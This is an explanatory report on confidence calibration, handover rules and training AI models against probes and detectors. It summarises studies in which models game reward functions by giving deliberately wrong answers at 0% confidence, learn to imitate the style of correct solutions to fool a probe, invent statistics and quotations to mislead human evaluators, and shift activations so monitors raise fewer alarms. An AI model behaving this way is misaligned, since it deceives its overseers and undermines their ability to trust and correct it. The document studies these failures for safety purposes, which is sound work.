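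### Why a wrong answer can pay

The alternative is to reward accurate confidence. Suppose a model has a chance p of being right and states a confidence q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, so on average it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

When a model's confidence is scored by squared error, its expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where q is its stated confidence and p is its true chance of being correct. The first term is zero when q = p, but the second can remain even when the confidence is perfectly calibrated. If p = 0.3, for example, a stated confidence of 30% still has an average penalty of 0.21. The model can avoid this penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, because p and q are then both zero.

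Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer changes the average to

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

An honest model now earns p², or 0.09 in the example, while the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0. Because p² grows with p, the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table shows average rewards when the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right.

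| What the model does | Brier penalty alone | 1 if right, minus Brier penalty | 1 if right, minus twice the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer at 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Gives its best answer at 90% | −0.57 | −0.27 | −0.84 |
| Gives a wrong answer at 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that the weights matter. If the Brier penalty is multiplied by k, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of being correct. This is above zero only when p is greater than 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, giving up scores better than an honest attempt on every question where the model's chance is below 50%. Even with k = 1, the incentive to try is slight on very hard questions, since a 5% chance gives an expected reward of only 0.0025.

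Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the formula in the middle column and call the method RLCR. They prove that the formula favours both the most accurate answer and honestly stated confidence. The proof extends to other honest scoring rules if they are bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough. It does not cover the logarithmic penalty, which is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can outweigh it on the hardest questions.

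Before training with the Brier penalty alone, one model answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. After training, it gave empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, but a developer tracking only calibration would have missed the failure because its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.

Applying the Brier reward only to the text that discusses and states confidence kept accuracy at 62%, but the AUROC was just 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Ma and colleagues separate the rewards for answer and confidence in a similar way.

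### Which rewards models gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and derive a test for it. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If honesty is the best policy for stating confidence, an honest model's expected reward changes with its chance of being right at the rate

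f(p) − g(p)

A right answer must never score lower than a wrong one given with the same confidence, even when that confidence is close to 0%. The Brier penalty alone fails this test because, at 0% confidence, a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. RLCR's formula barely passes, since both answers score 0, and doubling its Brier penalty would make it fail.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on two mathematics sets, BigMath and DeepMath, and on a version of HotpotQA from which they removed two of the supplied paragraphs at random, making some questions much harder.

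| Reward | Passes the test? | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 63% | 21% | 32% | 53% |
| Brier penalty only | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic penalty only | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | No | 20% | 2% | 27% | 0% |
| Correctness minus 2 × Brier penalty | No | 53% | 10% | 32% | 0% |
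| Correctness minus 0.19 × logarithmic penalty | Not below 0.5% confidence | 63% | 21% | 31% | 53% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | Yes | 63% | 20% | 31% | 51% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the derivation, since harder questions more often fall below the 50% line. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could overlook such selective gaming if overall accuracy rises during training.

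The model did not always follow the incentive that the theory predicts. On hard BigMath questions, which the model answers correctly about a third of the time, the doubled penalty should have made giving up worthwhile, but accuracy hardly changed. On DeepMath, the model gave up even on easy questions, which it can learn to answer correctly 53% of the time. It may have had less than a 50% chance of answering them correctly early in training and stopped trying before it could improve. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when gaming occurs.

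They also trained Qwen3-4B on two of the datasets and Gemma 4 E2B on one, and report that the results largely agreed with the theory. But Damani and colleagues saw no gaming when they trained a 7B model on HotpotQA with a logarithmic penalty, and the model still answered 59.5% of the test questions correctly. Their model was larger. Some of their training questions had missing paragraphs, but the test questions had all the relevant ones, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only when information was missing.

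Two fixes worked. One is to use a reward that passes the test, which in most cases kept accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone. The other is to keep the logarithmic penalty but reduce its weight to about 0.19. Giving up can then increase the reward only when the model's chance of being correct is below about 1.3%, and developers can remove even that incentive by limiting confidence figures to between about 0.5% and 99.5%. But passing the test doesn't guarantee good training. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic penalties passed but reached only 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath questions.

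For a handover rule, this kind of gaming is less dangerous than the overconfidence that comes from rewarding certainty. A model that gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence is reporting the right confidence for that answer, so the rule will pass the question to a person. However, people will also receive many questions the model could have answered.

Rewards that pass the test also differ in which mistakes they punish most. The Brier penalty treats overconfidence and underconfidence equally. The hybrid punishes overconfidence more. For a stated confidence c, it gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% loses 0.13 on average compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% loses 0.05. All these rewards are highest on average when the model states the true chance, so the difference wouldn't matter if training were perfect. In practice,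 models trained with rewards that punish underconfidence more came out more overconfident. The main exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where badly formatted answers lowered accuracy. A company that fears missed failures more than needless handovers could choose a reward that punishes overconfidence more.

### RLCR on unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and, separately, on mathematics. After answering, the model writes an analysis of what could be wrong and then states its confidence. The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR on familiar questions and, averaged across several sets, on unfamiliar ones such as trivia, commonsense and graduate-level science.

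| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
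| Mathematics | Five other sets | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR still roughly halves the calibration error. But the remaining expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 is seven times the figure on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues call it high. Finlay and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to state their confidence more accurately on mathematics and tested them on other tasks.

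After training on HotpotQA, the model's ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones carried over better than its calibration. The AUROC, which measures this ability, was almost unchanged at 0.68, so recalibrating on the new task could remove much of the remaining error. After training on mathematics, the AUROC fell to 0.60 on other subjects, and recalibration can't repair that drop.

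A separate classifier of the same size, trained to spot the RLVR model's errors, was nearly as well calibrated as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. On the unfamiliar sets, its ECE was 0.24 and its AUROC only 0.58. A model judging its own answer may have an advantage because it can draw on the internal representations that produced the answer.

Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

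The 0.03 may also be unusually good. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23, although the model's ECE on unfamiliar sets was 0.17, somewhat better than the older model's. The researchers also checked whether the Qwen2.5 model's confidence figures were consistent by adding up its confidence in different answers to the same question. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, even though only one answer could be right.

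## Can a model trained against a detector learn to look sure while wrong?

A model can learn to look sure while wrong, because training against a detector rewards every answer the detector accepts, including wrong ones. In one small experiment, a correctness probe gave a model's arithmetic solutions an average score of 0.99 after training, although most were wrong. In a larger experiment, training on probe scores made a model hallucinate less, and a separate detector still worked afterward. The result seems to depend on whether better answers are easier to produce than errors the detector misses, and on what else the training rewards.

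### Two ways to earn the reward

Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer the detector accepts and 0 for one it flags, and the detector never flags a right answer. The table shows how often a model gives each kind of answer to two questions. The "after" rows assume that training removes all flagged answers and keeps the ratio of right answers to unflagged wrong answers the same.

| Question | Right | Wrong and flagged | Wrong and missed |
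|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, before training | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Easier, after training | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Harder, before training | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Harder, after training | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The detector catches about 90% of the errors on both questions at first and none by the end. Accuracy on the easier question almost doubles, but a handover rule based on the detector would miss 9 errors per 100 answers instead of 5. On the harder question, it would miss 67 instead of 10. Real training wouldn't keep the proportions fixed, because it tends to favour whichever answer is already more common, as rewarding confidence does. That would improve results on the easier question and worsen them on the harder one.

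A model can also pass a detector by saying almost nothing. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a generator that was rewarded for writing hallucinations that were hard for a detector to catch. The researchers then used these hallucinations to improve the detector. Even after they added checks on the generator's output, it learned to write trivial or meaningless replies, or to refuse, so they had to add a separate penalty for such replies.

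### When the score enters only the reward

Developers can include a probe's score in the training loss. The training program then works backward through the probe to calculate how each of the model's weights affects the score. Often the quickest way to lower such a loss is to shift the activations slightly without improving the text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that with fixed probes, the loss could reach zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. New probes fitted from scratch could still detect the harmfulness, so training had made the old probes fail without erasing the information.

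Reinforcement learning uses the score differently. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the answer y, and R(y) the reward for that answer. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, change the weights in the direction

E[ R(y) × ∇ ln π(y) ]

Here E is an average over the answers the model samples, and ∇ ln π(y) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. The reward is a number that sets how hard training pushes towards each answer. The calculation is the same whether that number comes from a probe, a web search or a person.

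If a probe reads the activations of the model in training, though, the reward for a given text also depends on the model's weights. The true slope of the expected reward J then has an extra term:

∇J = E[ R(y) × ∇ ln π(y) ] + E[ ∇R(y) ]

The extra term measures how the score of the same text would change if the weights changed. This is the term that would push a model to disguise its activations, but policy-gradient methods leave it out. If the probe instead reads a frozen copy of the original model, R(y) depends only on the text, so the extra term is zero.

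This doesn't correct errors the detector misses. A wrong answer that gets a high score has a high R(y), and training makes it more likely whenever other answers to the same question score lower. Such answers can be rare at the start. If one answer in 5,000 is wrong but accepted, a training run that samples a million answers will reward about 200 of them.

### The dispute over training on model internals

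Researchers disagree about how much this protection helps. Some call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". Their main reason, given in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, is that optimization pressure on an interpretability method eventually degrades it. If they are right, developers who train on probes will lose a tool they need to check the finished model.

*Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire's summary of its own experiment, defends training a model against a detector. Goodfire's probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained could raise its reward only by writing different text. Goodfire also reports that the model's behaviour was far easier to change than its representations.

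There is also a mathematical argument for this side, which is that a reward that depends only on the text does not favor rotating a network's activations, a change that would ruin a probe. An engineer could make such a rotation and adjust the weights that read the activations, and the network would write exactly the same text.

Critics reply that reinforcement learning regularly finds behaviour that no gradient points to directly, which is why people use it. Putting the score in the reward may therefore only slow the exploitation. They also argue that a model's activations produce its text, so training that changes the text will change the activations too, possibly in ways that hide errors.

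Some evidence supports this last point. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Realigning the activations, as Duan did after ordinary fine-tuning, restored the probes in all nine cases tested.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers penalized a model whenever a probe detected cheating on its tasks. In one run the model never cheated, so its behaviour alone would have suggested complete success. Every alarm was therefore false, but the model's representations still drifted in a direction that set off fewer alarms, which made the probe look more accurate during training. After testing the probe on earlier examples of cheating, the researchers concluded that it would probably misclassify real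 cheating later on.

Researchers also disagree about whether to keep refitting the probe during training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against continuously updated probes made the model safer and more honest, and new probes could still read both properties afterward. Other researchers worry that repeated refitting will eventually produce a model that no probe can read, and the paper leaves open what stronger optimization would do.

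The two sides are partly discussing different failures. Running the detector on a frozen copy of the model prevents the model from earning a reward by disguising its activations, and the mathematical argument for this is sound. But the model can still earn a reward with text that the detector misjudges on the frozen copy, and the detector may be less accurate when it reads the trained model in use. Research on monitor evasion has found that models can learn to get past detectors that affect only the reward, so the remaining disagreement is about how often this happens in ordinary training.

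### When people are the detector

A detector can also be a person who decides whether to approve an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder for people to spot.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People were too slow to score every answer during training, so the researchers used substitutes. For reading, one reward model imitated human judgements of such arguments and another imitated general chatbot preferences. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple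 tests of their own.

After the model was trained, 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. The table shows the results before and after training and the change in approval in percentage points.

| Task | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
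|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy on the tasks barely improved, so the extra approval was mostly unearned. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

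They were also often sure of their mistakes. On the reading task, they approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after training. On programming, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. The confidence ratings aren't proper probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%.

The trained model was better than the earlier model at arguing for wrong answers. It invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing, whereas the earlier model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The earlier model also sometimes contradicted itself halfway through an argument, which revealed that it was wrong. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of those that did so passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. A wrong program from the earlier model passed 58.3% of the benchmark's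 tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. On the reading task, this reward did not improve the arguments, so they were generally unconvincing and many evaluators said they were unsure. On programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading answers, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

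The researchers tried a kind of probe that works well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's errors. The probe was trained on a pair of simple statements about being a helpful assistant, so this is another failure of transfer. The result doesn't show that the model's activations held no information about the errors.

### Was the training realistic?

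The size of these effects is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the experiment's code and found that the model was given only a small part of each story during training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story.

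In that setting, the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so there was little to reward except persuasive writing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward model, the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

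In a further test, the researchers kept the newer model but took the full story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't improve, but the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to the original fall in accuracy.

The critics reran only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, so their results can't show whether people would still have approved more wrong answers. They found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions were cut short and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not repeat the programming training. Wen's team told the critics that it had limited the information deliberately, since people in practice often can't check a long source. However, the original paper doesn't mention the shortened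 stories.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. People approved more wrong answers from the trained models, so this kind of training can produce errors that look right. But the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval does so to the same degree. The reading results are best understood as a case where neither the model nor its judge had the evidence. This happens in practice, for instance when a user asks about a document the model hasn't received and nobody checks the reply.

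### Hallucination probes as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own invented claims. They used probes because checking facts is expensive. They estimate that 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 if a large model had searched the web for every check, compared with about $3,800 using probes.

Their method, called RLFR, uses four probes. One finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. These two make up the monitoring system. When it flags a claim, the model has to maintain the claim, retract it or correct it. The remaining two probes judge the result, one for retractions and one for corrections, and their scores go into the reward:

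reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original, untrained model judges legibility and relevance by reading the text. The three parts are multiplied, so a reply that scores well on the probe but is unreadable or off topic gets a low reward. The researchers also steered the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions, so that it couldn't simply retract everything.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of the frozen original model as it processed the new text. After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure has three parts:

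| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged errors themselves | 13 |

Only the first part is a change in what the model writes without help. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to pick one. Much of the benefit needs no training, since the original model achieved a total reduction of about 31% with the monitoring system and inserted corrections. Goodfire attributes 24.9 points of that reduction to preventing later errors.

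A handover rule would use the monitoring probes, which had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 on the trained model. If the model writes 1,000 hallucinated claims, the monitor catches 560, misses 440 and wrongly flags about 100 sound claims. The model corrects about 123 of the 560 caught claims, properly retracts about 202 and handles the other 235 badly.

The monitoring scores were never part of the reward, so this result doesn't show that a detector still works after a model is trained against it. The model was rewarded for good corrections and retractions, as judged by the other two probes, not for making an invented claim look sound to the monitor. The precision and recall figures also describe only the trained model, so they don't show whether the monitor worked better before training.

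Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes more directly. After training, they used the probes to choose among candidate corrections, reading activations from either the original model or the trained one. The success rates were essentially the same, so training had not shifted the model's activations enough to spoil the probes' ranking. However, the comparison used only one training run.

The researchers also checked whether the model had found a shortcut to a good score. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not become vague. In 1,000 blind comparisons, a judging model preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

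A weakness of the study is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results. If Gemini tends to mark a certain kind of false claim as correct, the probes will have learned to do the same, and more claims of that kind would count as an improvement. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. They also acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with longer training.

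### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, had the opposite result. It used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters and a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine all of the three or four numbers it is given to reach a target. A simple program can check the answers.

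They trained the model for 100 updates with that checker as the reward, then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of its reasoning, just before the answer. The probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be right.

The score worked well as an uncertainty signal. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. When the system kept only answers that scored at least 0.86, it answered about half the time and was right 98% of the time when it did.

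Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the only reward. They ran this training twice, once from the model trained with the checker and once from an earlier version trained only on examples. The table shows the averages during training. The checker's score is close to accuracy, but a wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.1.

| Update | Checker-trained start: probe | Checker-trained start: checker | Example-trained start: probe | Example-trained start: checker |
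|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The project reports that accuracy fell 25 points for the checker-trained start and 22 for the example-trained one, but on different measures. The 25 is the drop in the checker's score during training, while the 22 is the drop in the share of problems that the model's first answer solved in a later test. On that later test, the checker-trained start lost 31 points.

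By the end, the probe was useless for deciding when to hand over. Its average score was 0.99, so more than nine in ten answers must have scored above the old threshold of 0.86, and most of those answers were wrong. In the run that started from the example-trained model, average confidence exceeded the checker's score by 0.82.

The model had learned to imitate the style of a correct solution. In the probe's training data, correct solutions tended to have tidy, step-by-step reasoning and phrases such as "this works", so the probe had learned to respond to the style as well as the arithmetic. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven features of that style. At least three appeared in 15% of solutions after training on the checker, and in all solutions after training on the probe from the example-trained start. With the probe, the correlation between style and correctness also fell from 0.32 to 0.03.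 One of these solutions was meant to reach 25 but gave an expression that equals 84.

The probe's score entered training only through the reward, and no gradient passed through the probe, so the project's phrase "gradient access" is a misleading explanation of the failure. The experiment is a counterexample to the idea that keeping gradients out of a detector is enough to keep it safe.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that training changed the role of the probe's direction. Before training, pushing the model's activations along this direction had no clear effect on accuracy, but after training, it gave accuracy 8 points higher than a push in a random direction. With only 97 test cases, this difference could easily be due to chance.

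Two weaker uses of the probe did no harm. In one version, the researchers multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, which capped the reward for a wrong answer at 0.1. In the other, the probe's scores determined which four of eight attempts the model learned from, and the checker still supplied the reward. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% in the first version and 59.8% in the second, compared with 58.3% for training on the checker alone, but neither gain was statistically reliable. Both versions need a checker, so they don't help with open-ended tasks, where developers most want a probe.

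### Why the outcomes differed

The two probe experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Prasad and colleagues | Yeung and Ramaswamy |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| What the probe scored | A correction or retraction | Whether the coming answer was right |
| Other parts of the reward | Legibility and relevance | None |
| Model whose activations the probe read | The original, frozen throughout | A copy replaced each round by the latest version |
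| Training | 360 steps | 100 updates |
| Result | Fewer hallucinations | Large loss of accuracy |

The most obvious difference, how the scored copy is treated, is probably not the main one. Replacing the copy each round lets changes in the model's activations affect its later rewards, which a permanently frozen copy prevents. But the model succeeded mainly by changing its writing style, and that style might well have scored highly with a frozen copy too.

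How hard it is to earn the reward properly seems to matter more. A model that doubts a claim can always retract it, and the retraction probe rewards that. A small model that can't solve a puzzle still has to produce an answer, and imitating a good solution is much easier than finding one. This matches the worked example at the start of the section, where the harder question ended with mostly missed errors.

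Two other results fit this explanation. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when rewards from automatic checks teach a model to bluff, found that models better at producing checkable proof bluffed less. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, accuracy rose once the model could see the story and so could find the right answer.

A probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well training against it will work. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a probe to reward a model for writing programming puzzles that another model would solve in one to three of eight attempts. Their probe was far weaker than the Stanford one, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet when the other model attempted the puzzles, the share that were suitable had risen from 10% to 20%. Training on the other model's real results instead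 of the probe raised it to only 14%.

Like Prasad and colleagues, they scored the text with a frozen model and did not rely on the probe alone. They gave a fixed penalty to any puzzle that failed to run. Even so, the model learned a narrow way to score well on the probe. The share of puzzles about its most common topic, sorting, rose from 32% to 74%. Using the lower score of two probes reduced this only to 69%, and the share of suitable puzzles fell to 17%. On mathematics problems, the training run collapsed when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving too far from the original model.

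Selecting outputs by a signal can also break the signal's link with success, even when the model's weights stay the same. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robot-control model whose internal features appeared to be associated with success. The system generated several possible movements and chose the one with the best feature score. The scores went up, but the robot completed only one of four tasks, the same as with random choices. The original model completed all four, and another way of generating movements, without the scores, completed three. Four tasks are too few to measure the size of the effect.

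No experiment here changed only one of these conditions, so their relative importance is uncertain. Training length is the largest gap. In the Stanford run that started from the checker-trained model, the probe and the checker roughly agreed for the first 30 updates before diverging, so a developer who stopped there would have reported a success. The hallucination experiment showed no such divergence in its 360 steps, but one might have appeared with more training.

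## What does a weakened signal do to a handover rule?

When an uncertainty signal weakens, more errors end up in the unflagged work, which nobody checks, and the people reviewing the flagged work may not notice. If a model has learned to look sure while wrong, the unflagged work can contain a larger share of errors than the model's work overall. Checking a random sample of unflagged work is the most general safeguard because it doesn't depend on the signal, but it will usually miss a rare attack.

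### An illustration with 10,000 tasks

In a hypothetical example, a model completes 10,000 tasks and gets 1,000 of them wrong. A handover rule flags 80% of the wrong results and 5% of the right ones, so people review 800 + 450 = 1,250 tasks. The other 8,750 go out unchecked, and 200 of them (2.3%) are wrong.

The company then gives the model less familiar work. The model now gets 2,500 tasks wrong, and the rule flags 50% of the errors and 10% of the correct results. In the last row of the table, the model has also learned to appear confident, and the rule flags only 5% of its errors.

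| | Errors flagged | Needless handovers | Errors missed | Share of unflagged work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 800 | 450 | 200 | 2.3% |
| After the shift | 1,250 | 750 | 1,250 | 15.6% |
| After the model learns to look sure | 125 | 750 | 2,375 | 26.0% |

With no rule at all, 25% of the work would be wrong. The unflagged work in the last row is worse than that because the rule removes 10% of the right results but only 5% of the wrong ones. If e is the share of all results that are wrong, h the share of errors flagged and f the share of right results flagged, then

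error rate of unflagged work = e(1 − h) / [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

This is lower than e only when h is greater than f. The reviewers in the last row can still correct the 125 errors they receive, so the company is slightly better off than with no review. But they would have found about 219 errors in 875 tasks picked at random.

Harder work and a weaker signal together raise the share of unflagged work that is wrong much more than either does alone. With harder work alone, where 25% of results are wrong and the signal is unchanged, 6.6% of unflagged work would be wrong. With a weaker signal alone, where 10% of results are wrong, the share would be 5.8%.

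The reviewers would have trouble noticing the change. The share of their tasks that are wrong falls only from 64% to 62.5% after the shift, while the error rate in the unflagged work rises almost sevenfold. In the last row, they receive fewer tasks than at the start, and six out of seven are right. A manager could easily conclude that the model has improved, and then cut the review team.

### The load on reviewers

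After the shift, people have 2,000 tasks to review instead of 1,250. If they only have time for 1,250, chosen at random from the flagged tasks, the other 750 go out unread with about 469 errors. The error rate in unreviewed work then rises from 15.6% to 19.6%. Needless handovers make this worse because they take time away from real errors, and reviewers who mostly see good work may start approving work too quickly.

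*READY or Not* gives a formula for the reliability of the whole system, people included:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × r

Here c is the share of tasks the system accepts without review, a is the accuracy of those tasks, and r is the share of handed-over tasks that people resolve correctly. The formula also gives the lowest r that meets a target. If the company in the example wants 95% of all results to be right, its reviewers must correctly resolve at least 76% of the tasks they receive before the shift. After the shift, even perfect reviewers would bring the total to only 87.5%. According to the paper, r may depend on the threshold, because the cases a rule hands over can be harder than average.

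The paper applies this to 16 AI agents that answered audit questions about patient records, using their stated confidence as the signal. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For GPT-5.4 to qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of its cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. That is 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, even though the two models were almost equally accurate. The review rates depend on an assumption about how well the reviewers perform.

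### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The system returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. This share is called coverage. The method works with any model, however badly calibrated.

The engineer takes n questions with known answers and gives each one a score, for example

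score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right answer

The threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 questions (n = 99), k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set for each new question includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

The proof assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the other 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right answer is in the set. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the old and new questions arrive makes no difference to the probabilities.

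A simple handover rule accepts an answer when it is the only one in the set and passes every other question to a person. The coverage guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 sets contain a single answer and that 100 of the 1,000 leave out the right one. Coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but if all 100 misses are in the single-answer sets, 20% of the accepted answers are wrong.

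A later method, conformal risk control, instead limits the average of a chosen loss, which could count both errors and handovers. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that this method also assumes exchangeability.

### An audit of the guarantee

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) broke the exchangeability assumption without changing the questions or retraining the models. They changed only quantization and temperature, two settings that companies often adjust to save memory or vary a model's output. The deployed model always had 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. They calibrated the threshold either with those settings or with one of eleven other combinations.

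They tested eight small models on four datasets, with a coverage target of 0.90. The table gives averages over the models.

| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
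| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

A change of temperature can cause this. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives 60% to a wrong answer, 25% to the right one, and 10% and 5% to two others. With a cutoff of 15%, the set contains two answers, so a person sees the question. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100%, which gives 83%, 14%, 2% and 1%. The right answer is now below the cutoff, so only the wrong one remains in the set. The handover rule accepts it, although the model still ranks the answers in the same order.

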